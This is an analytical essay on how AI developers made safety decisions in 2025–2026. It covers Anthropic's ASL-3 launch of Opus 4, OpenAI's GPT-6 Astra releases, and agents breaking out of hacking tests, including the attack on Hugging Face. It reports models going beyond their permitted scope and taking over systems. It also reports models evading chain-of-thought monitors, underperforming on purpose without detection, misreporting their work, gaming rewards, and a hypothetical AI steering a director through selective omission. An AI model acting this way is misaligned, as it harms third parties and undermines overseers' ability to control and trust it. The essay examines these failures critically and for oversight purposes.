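Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. The main worry was biological weapons. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a TIME article reporting that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build such weapons. The post also points out that policies like Anthropic's were voluntary.

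Anthropic could be cautious because it had prepared the safeguards early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it started work on them when its latest model was still Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. The safeguards were ready by the time Opus 4 was, so staff who doubted the model's safety could ask for extra protection without asking for a delay. If the safeguards had been six months from completion, the same rule would have required Anthropic to hold the model back for six months, and its evaluators would have had a strong incentive to find that Opus 4 was far below the threshold.

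The rule established that the model needed stronger safeguards, but not whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic wrote the standard for that, narrowed it that same month, and judged whether the safeguards met it. The doubt about capability also persisted. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a precaution adopted because of such doubt can become permanent if the doubt is never resolved.

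### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI reasoned similarly the following year about a model's hacking ability. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in its forthcoming model, Astra, and it announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

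The conclusion rested on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion. Without waiting for firmer evidence, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also arranged for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. OpenAI later cited the doubt about Astra as one reason for its wider pause in training, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

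On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of hacking skill, but OpenAI was concerned that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. It also had experts assess Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI reports that in both exercises the model found previously unknown flaws and used them in working attacks.

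The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, set Astra 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Critical threshold is defined by attacks on hardened targets, so a developer that wanted to avoid the label could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell short. To its credit, OpenAI applied the label anyway.

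OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for a release, and the evidence was mixed. On a set of deliberately tricky requests for help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a deliberate opportunity to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

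Other results were worse. OpenAI catches misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports these findings alongside the good ones, but stresses that they came largely from tests where staff had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

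The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a very different result on that last point when it tested Astra in simulations before the release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of the runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some runs, Astra reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. AISI cautioned that it had run these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and that the model may have realised it was in a simulation.

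AISI and OpenAI may well have ranked the two models in opposite orders because they tested them in different situations. OpenAI had modelled its traps on the Hugging Face attack, and a model can improve in the kind of situation that worries its developer while getting worse in another. The missing safeguards do not explain the opposite rankings, because OpenAI's trap tests also measured behaviour without active safeguards. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card an explanation of how the trap tests related to Astra's training and a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

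That warning matters a lot when tests find no attempts to cheat. If a model never tries to cheat in 100 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would get through all 100 without an attempt about one time in twenty. However many tests OpenAI ran, they also covered only situations its staff had thought of.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying it could not rule out the Critical level and two days after confirming that level. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow over the next few days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later for people doing defensive work.

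An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", first because the company had paused everything after the Hugging Face attack and then because it took extra time over safety. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring might mistake customers' legitimate work for misuse, even when that work had nothing to do with security. A ChatGPT user might then have to review the action before Astra continued. For firms that build on the model through OpenAI's API, the task would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

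### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. The public account comes mostly from what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper, and other articles largely repeat it.

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that earlier models tended to slack off when a task became hard, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But the new version was also more likely to carry on without asking for permission and to use outside tools when that was unsafe, and it was less honest about what it had and had not done. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either scope or reporting.

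The two changes may be connected. Suppose a customer asks Marlow to repair a program, and the repair requires a password Marlow hasn't been given. A lazy agent would give up, a persistent one would look for another way to do the repair, and one that is too persistent would use a password it had found in a colleague's files. Marlow's reward rule gives a point for every repair, so it encourages both finding a legitimate alternative and using the stolen password. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

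Someone had to judge how much overstepping was acceptable in return for extra persistence, because no test score can settle that. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, and it held GPT-6.1 back on those grounds even though the model had become more useful. This time its evaluations had measured the faults, so it didn't have to rely on testers' impressions alone.

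Some circumstances made the refusal easier. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers missed an improvement but kept the service they had. OpenAI had also just halted training and other work with its most capable models because of the 20 September incident, which involved a different model. Launching an agent known to exceed its permissions would have been awkward at that time.

OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the system card quoted by Zvi. But GPT-6.2 omitted known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6, and poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have reported obstacles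 much better than GPT-6.1 did. The press accounts give no scores for GPT-6.1, however, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved enough to meet OpenAI's standard for release or OpenAI changed that standard.

### Why the thresholds led to conditions and not refusals

| Case | What somebody had to show | Written danger threshold? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | That it was bad enough to stop | None for sycophancy | Full launch, then withdrawal |
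| Claude Opus 4 | That it was far below the threshold, or else it needed ASL-3 | Yes | Launch with stronger safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | That the safeguards were sufficient for a Critical model | Yes | Some weeks' delay, then a restricted launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | That it stayed within its scope and reported honestly | None cited for these faults | No release |

Both companies wrote their thresholds to determine how much protection a model needs, so a company can still launch a model that crosses one if the safeguards are ready. GPT-6.2 Astra followed the same pattern. It was the first model OpenAI released after finding that it had reached the High level in AI self-improvement, and according to Zvi, the company responded with closer monitoring and checks on the model's alignment. He credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached that level, but he doubts that the measures would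 be enough when they mattered most.

The thresholds did affect what happened. Without one, Anthropic could have treated its uncertainty about Opus 4 as a reason to change nothing. OpenAI had to explain publicly why a model at its most dangerous level was fit for sale, and it published evidence against its own case. The threshold's role in Astra's delay is less clear, because the spokesperson who explained the delay to Fortune also cited the Hugging Face attack.

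For the most severe dangers, though, a threshold that leads only to more safeguards leaves the hardest decision to judgement: when the safeguards are too weak for any release. The company itself made that judgement for Opus 4 and Astra. The test would be firmer if the developer wrote down which result would stop the launch before it ran the tests. Marlow's developer might decide in June, for instance, not to release the model if outside testers can get past the safeguards within a week. By September, the sales staff will have made their promises, and the developer will be much more inclined to treat a narrow failure as a pass.

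OpenAI's testers noticed something about GPT-4o that its measurements had missed, and the company overruled them. With Astra, experts helped to confirm a danger that a perfect but suspect test score had only suggested. Expert impressions should not always override measurements, though, because experts can also be wrong, or grow fond of a model they have worked on for months. A company should ask whether each piece of evidence would look different if the feared problem were real. User ratings in April 2025, for example, did not reveal the problem with GPT-4o. A model's good behaviour in a safety test is also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested, and Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra had.

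Much about these decisions is unknown. OpenAI has not said how many testers were uneasy about GPT-4o or how senior they were. Outsiders do not know whether anyone at Anthropic argued for holding back Opus 4, or whether the company would have waited if the ASL-3 safeguards had been late. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, partly to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders do not know whether the Safety Advisory Group was unanimous, or whether leadership had seen AISI's results by 3 September, since those became public only later that month. OpenAI wrote before the release that this stage of AI development requires "a willingness to slow down". It did slow down, but it has not said whether anyone proposed cancelling Astra, or what test result would have persuaded leadership to do so.

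## Which safety outcomes did nobody decide?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during safety tests. Nobody at the company had decided that they should. Such an outcome can be traced only to the absence of a possible check, whereas a launch can be traced to a recommendation and the person who accepted it. Social scientists have long studied how organisations produce results that none of their members chose, and three of their explanations help us understand what happened at AI developers in 2025 and 2026.

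### Garbage cans, silences and accepted damage

In "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" (1972), Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described organisations with unclear goals, where people only partly understand how the work produces results and decision-makers come and go. Universities were their main example. They argued that in such organisations, problems, ready-made solutions, people with limited energy, and occasions for making a choice arrive more or less independently. Each occasion is like a garbage can, and what ends up in it depends largely on what is around at the time.

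In their computer simulation, ten decision-makers faced ten choices and twenty problems. Sometimes they worked on a problem until they solved it. Often they made a choice before any problem had become attached to it, which is called "oversight", or only after its problems had moved to another choice, which is called "flight". If the developer of Marlow, the hypothetical software model, signs a testing contract on Monday and an engineer first wonders about the test network on Thursday, the company has decided by oversight. Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts reran the simulation in 2001 and found that its decision-makers moved from choice to choice together, very unlike the independent streams described in the written theory. It is safer to use the model to describe how timing matters than to make predictions.

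In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that a powerful group may never need to win a dispute if only harmless questions come up. They were replying to political scientists who measured power by looking at who won open disputes. They describe a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at a faculty meeting and then says nothing. He may be afraid of seeming disloyal, expect to be alone, or assume that the university will bury his proposal. Their 1963 article, "Decisions and Nondecisions", distinguishes such silence from deciding not to act, since a committee that hears a proposal and rejects it has made a decision. An organisation's ordinary values and procedures can keep a grievance from becoming an issue even if nobody plots to suppress it.

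Critics such as Raymond Wolfinger asked how anyone could study an event that didn't happen. A researcher can always call silence a sign of suppression, when people may simply have been content. The theory is reliable only where someone had a grievance and evidence of it survives.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the American space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Under the original design, hot gas should never have damaged these seals. Engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, analysed it, concluded that there was enough safety margin and flew again. When later flights came back with worse damage, they judged it partly against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which repeated departures from a rule come to seem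 acceptable when no visible harm follows. The people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures, and each step looked reasonable to experts.

Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the night before it. That night, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting because of the cold, NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. She argues that years of accepting damage shaped how everyone on the call heard the warning. But someone with authority heard it and chose to launch, so the launch was a deliberate decision.

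### Who was supposed to check the connection?

Anthropic tests its models' ability to hack by having them look for secret information in a fictional company's network. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the exercises that went wrong. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, a model went beyond the exercise and gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts its first search had missed.

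Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and writes that neither company knew about it. Anthropic had assumed that the environment was sealed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, because real attackers use it, and that access was unintentionally enabled in this environment. Irregular now plans to agree on each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers, which suggests that the two companies had understood this test differently.

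Irregular also missed that the fictional target in one exercise shared its name with a real website, which it normally checks for. The company attributes this to a human oversight, says the site was not widely known, and notes that new websites appear constantly. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are three different causes and that Irregular doesn't say which one applied. The cause matters because repeating the name check before every run would help if the website had appeared after the first check, but not if somebody had searched carelessly.

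Neither company has named a person or team whose job it was to check the isolation. Anthropic writes that either side could have tested the connections beforehand, watched the logs live or reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that it is making its fixes as though it alone were responsible. That is a reasonable way to make fixes, but it doesn't settle whose job the check was.

The question matters because two companies that share a job can do it less reliably than one company that owns it. As an invented example, suppose a careful check finds an open connection nine times out of ten. If one company is responsible for the check and always does it, an open connection gets through 10% of the time. If two companies each do the check only half the time, independently, because each expects the other to do it, an open connection gets through 30% of the time. A simple remedy is a contract that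 assigns the network test to one company and requires it to send the result to the other.

In August, Meta reported a similar case, in which one of its models hacked another company during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Reuters, 2026). Huo (2026) called Meta's public statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, an interview for the American broadcaster NPR. Outsiders therefore can't tell what Meta assumed about the connection or whether it asked for proof that the network was closed. Even if the error was entirely Irregular's, Meta chose the contractor and supplied the model, so it could have made such proof a condition of the test.

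OpenAI also named Irregular, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, and the software blogger Willison (2026) noted that Google later confirmed breaches during an Irregular test. Several rivals relied on the same supplier and none of them caught the problem in time, which looks more like an industry habit than one team's carelessness. The open connection was an accidental outcome, but trusting a partner's word about the network was probably a decision by default.

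In a separate test that summer, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took unauthorised actions online, which nobody had planned.

That behaviour also contributed to Anthropic's incidents. In July the company described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it withdrew that reading in September. Its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution and mixed signals about whether the systems were real, so nobody there had considered this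 risk and accepted it.

### Why a large security drive missed the tests

Three months before these discoveries, Anthropic had started a company-wide drive to improve its security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its previous work. A general lack of attention to security is therefore a poor explanation for what happened. Anthropic says the drive failed to cover evaluations, especially those that other firms ran. The January incident had already happened by April, but nobody knew about it.

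The garbage can model fits these events fairly well. In April, Anthropic had a solution available, engineers and a hardening programme, and applied it to the problems people were worried about then, such as theft of its models and the rapid spread of agents among its staff. The test networks belonged to different people, some of them at another company. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own records and stopped all its hacking evaluations. The networks were no more dangerous that week than they had been in June, but the problem, the people and an occasion to act were now present at the same time.

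A deliberate decision to prioritise would look much the same from outside, however. Someone may have listed everything that needed protection in April, judged theft of the models to be worse than a leak from a test, and left the tests for later. Anthropic hasn't published how it chose what the drive would cover.

Bachrach and Baratz would have asked whose problems got onto the agenda. Most of the measures that Anthropic describes protect the company, its models or its customers' data. Irregular observes that most security systems exist to defend an organisation, and that few tools protect third parties from an AI model working inside that organisation. The organisations that the models broke into had no part in planning the tests. If security staff see their job as defending their own company, the interests of outsiders can stay off the agenda even if nobody wishes them harm.

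This is only an interpretation. Neither company's account mentions anyone who raised the danger to outsiders without success, so the case doesn't meet the standard that Wolfinger and other critics rightly set. It does count as a non-decision in the looser sense that an issue fell off the agenda.

### Errors in training

Anthropic has also disclosed training mistakes that involved no contractor. In spring 2025, early versions of Claude Opus 4 would follow dangerous instructions, for example by helping to plan a terrorist attack. The model's system card has a section on the problem. Staff found that they had accidentally left out the only training dataset that covered harmful standing instructions of the kind a deployer might write. Restoring it largely fixed the problem (Fortune, 2025).

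Nobody intended this outcome, and it did not last long because the evaluators happened to test for the behaviour that the missing data should have prevented. There was so little redundancy that one forgotten file removed a whole kind of protection, and the company discovered this from the model's behaviour, not by checking a list of what the training run was supposed to contain.

A second error was harder to see in a model's behaviour. Developers try to keep a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, away from the software that grades the model, because rewarding reasoning that looks harmless may teach the model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic has confirmed that a fraction of its training runs accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the grader, and traced this to several misconfigurations. According to thezvi's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 Risk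 Report also covers the exposure.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an early error that exposed a small amount of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of training. A larger error, which the post says Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, exposed about 8% of the chains of thought. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so it went unnoticed through the training of three models. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its whole process after the first error.

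Repetition alone doesn't make this normalisation of deviance. The engineers Vaughan studied knew about the damaged seals and accepted them, whereas nobody at Anthropic could have accepted the larger error while it was unnoticed. The theory better fits how some staff handled warnings. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them. Software flagged suspicious tasks, such as those where a model could earn its reward by cheating, and a person then had to judge each flag. Some reviewers dismissed valid flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. A reviewer who has dismissed fifty flags with no visible consequences will find it easier to dismiss the next. But Anthropic doesn't explain why its reviewers erred, and overwork could have had the same effect.

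In other respects Anthropic did what NASA had failed to do. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems, and put those back only after repairing them. This account comes from Anthropic itself, but most outsiders know less about training errors at other developers. A developer that publishes its mistakes will also look worse than one that doesn't disclose the same mistakes.

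### Choices that pass to machines unnoticed

Who makes a decision can also change without any error. At first, Marlow's head of evaluation reads every test log, using AI-written summaries as a guide. The summaries prove accurate, so in the second month she opens only the logs they mention. By the sixth month she opens none. She still signs the test report, but an AI system now determines what counts as a finding. This is a decision by default, because nobody at the company saw it as an option and chose it.

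*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a more sinister hypothetical case. A research director called Yusuf Ali relies on reports from an AI system that has been right for months. The system tells him that a promising way to detect models that deliberately underperform in tests works less well as models grow. The figures are true, but the report leaves out that researchers could fix the problem, and Ali moves resources elsewhere. A record of the meeting would show that he had authority, evidence and reasons, but not that fixing the method was an option.

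No such event is known to have happened. Levy and colleagues also asked eight researchers to assess Ali's case and four others. On average, the researchers estimated that an AI system with hidden aims would raise the chance of a harmful decision by about 20 to 30 percentage points, but they disagreed sharply, and none of them ranked Ali's case as the most dangerous. Eight people's estimates about invented situations are weak evidence of how likely any of this is. The study also excludes automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when nothing is trying to persuade them. That is probably the more common problem today, because an AI system with no hidden aims can still leave the crucial fact out of a summary by mistake.

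Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents provides two modest examples. The company used AI agents to find the records it needed to review, and they missed the group that contained the January incident. It also tested new software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness. This software would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

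Anthropic chose to use AI for both jobs, though it had little alternative. Its later, wider search covered about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter selected. People still direct the company's research, according to a November 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But METR also saw signs that AI systems working alone would soon contribute more. A company that uses AI this way can leave undecided how often a person checks the material behind the summary.

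Checking a few summaries at random against the full logs is more useful than it may seem. Suppose Marlow's head of evaluation receives 50 summaries a month, one of which omits something that would change her mind. If she checks five, she has a 10% chance of finding the omission that month and a 72% chance of finding at least one within a year. That would be too late to save a programme like the one in Ali's story, but she would learn how far she can rely on the summaries.

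### When is "it was an accident" a good answer?

Even when an error is an accident, the lack of a check that would have caught it can be a choice about time and money. Irregular writes that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves at least thousands of simulations, and somebody agreed to that schedule. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards, which was also a choice. It also kept adding training tasks for some time after its reviewers had begun to fall behind.

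None of these choices was necessarily wrong at the time. Customers want test results before a launch, and checking everything would leave less time for finding out what a model can do. Outsiders can't learn from the published accounts who made the choices, or whether anyone asked for more time or more reviewers, so they can't tell whether the checks were skipped deliberately or by default.

Hindsight makes all of this look more obvious than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known historical conflict and estimate how likely various endings had been. Those who had been told the actual ending rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, and mostly didn't realise that knowing it had influenced them. Anyone who reads about Anthropic's incidents today also knows how they turned out.

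The people who reviewed the records arguably deserve some leniency, because there were only six such runs in 141,006. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the records, more than 1,400 of them, would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. According to Irregular, the trouble usually came late in a run, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design. But Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before selling such tests.

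Missing the open connection is harder to excuse. It was there whether or not a model used it, so anyone who tested the network before the first run could have found it without reading the records. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability, which by its own account is safe only if the test is properly contained. In August it admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence. With the other safeguards off, the staff had good reason at the time to check that layer.

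The wording of the instructions is more plausibly an honest mistake. Telling a model that it has no internet access sounds harmless, and few people would have predicted that a model might cite this as a reason to disregard what it was seeing. Anthropic now advises its partners to write such limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") and to check the isolation before every evaluation.

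METR has agreed to investigate the incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees as well as its records. The transcripts record what the models did, but METR can learn only from the staff whether anyone had asked for a test of the network and what answer they got.

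## What did OpenAI decide before and after its agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability exchanged messages, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, but some of its staff had known for weeks that agents were communicating and getting past restrictions. Two weeks before the attack, these staff looked into an alarm and let the test continue.

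Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI describes its own decisions in *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, and the figures of 1,200 and 700 come from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

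| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided, and on what information | How it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | The test continues after a security alarm | On-call staff; responders had found that the agents were using a message board | Deliberate decision |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after a break-in to one of its own systems | Nobody named; leaders did not know about the message board | Non-decision about the message board |
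| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody | Accidental outcome |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion | Deliberate decision |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible and blocks the test | Incident responders, after an alarm and an exchange with Hugging Face | Deliberate decision |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | The company, citing a need for better safeguards | Deliberate decision |
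| 26 August | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood, publish their reports | OpenAI, which invited the investigators and set the dates they would cover | Deliberate decision |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | The company, which had planned smaller runs first to check its safeguards | Deliberate decision |
| 20 September | A model in training gains limited internet access | Nobody; the model used a configuration error | Accidental outcome, though a monitor caught it |
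| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | The company, citing the 20 September incident | Deliberate decision |
| 1 October | Training resumes | The company, after testing its new defences | Deliberate decision |

OpenAI almost never names a person in these accounts, so outsiders can often tell that the company made a choice, but not who made it or who disagreed.

### The test and the warnings

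OpenAI deliberately ran the test without the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking. It said it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. It doesn't name anyone who approved the set-up. It also doesn't explain why it let agents share a service through which they could reach one another, so that looks like a decision made by default.

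The choice of tasks also mattered. The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and its creators estimate that 30–40% of them are impossible. In OpenAI's own runs, no model solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI considers these unsolved tasks a significant reason why the agents started looking for ways around their restrictions. It could have given the agents a way to report that a task seemed impossible and stop. Deleting every unsolved task wasn't a good option, because a test of dangerous abilities needs some that only a better model will solve.

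The first known warning came during training in late May, before the July test. An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This is the clearest deliberate decision before the attack, because people knew the main facts and could have stopped the run. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone more senior agreed.

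On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to the supplier. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was.

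One team saw the message board in May and the responders identified it in June, but the leaders did not have this information in July. The leaders dealt with the flaw that had let the agents in, but never had to decide whether to keep running agents that were working together to break out of their limits. As far as is known, no one tried to keep that question off the agenda.

The decision of 27 June is easier to excuse than the restart. Alarms are normal in a hacking test, and someone on call may see many that mean nothing. But by 7 July the agents had taken over a working company system that was not part of the exercise, and OpenAI restarted two days after discovering this. Two employees had also emailed executives some months earlier about weak monitoring of tests. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs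 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical and concludes from the same report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

### Why Hugging Face knew about the attack first

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July but did not say who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

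On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own systems. Investigators found login details for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about the login details. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that this exchange was when OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

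OpenAI was slower partly because its alarms covered its own infrastructure, while the damage was at Hugging Face. The activity that set off the alarm on 19 July had played no part in the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have taken even longer to connect them to the attack. Hugging Face might have done so first, because its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

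OpenAI had software that checked models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly on the coding agents its staff worked with, and much less on research such as this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack, and a monitor usually does better on an incident its designers already know about.

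Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* states that OpenAI intentionally disabled its monitoring for the test. But according to OpenAI's report, published the same day, the company had deliberately removed the filters that block dangerous requests, its infrastructure alarms were working, and it had not extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to this kind of work. The lack of reasoning monitoring may therefore have been a default that nobody had revisited as the models became more capable.

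### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period 26 June–13 July. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7–13 July, which is closer to what the investigators examined in practice, since nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later.

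The outsiders therefore investigated the agents but not the managers. Wijk and colleagues can describe in detail how the attack developed, but they had no mandate to ask why the test continued after 27 June or who restarted it. They neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked its claims. As a result, almost everything known about the company's decisions comes from the company itself.

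OpenAI gave the investigators generous access within those limits. It first planned a two-day visit to its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. It increased the number of agent records they could read from about 285 to about 1,300, and nine of its researchers spoke to them at some length. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues write that they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They describe the exercise as an excellent precedent.

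The investigators also acknowledge several weaknesses. They could not question the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not explain why many of the attacking agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

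One commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized only OpenAI, for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. The limit on scope seems more damaging than the power to redact, because readers can see where text is missing but can't see what the investigators would have found by asking a different question.

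On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knew about the possible dangers and did not isolate its experimental systems well enough. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denied that it systematically neglects safety and said the suit singles out one company for risks that all large developers face. If the case goes ahead, the on-call staff's records could become evidence.

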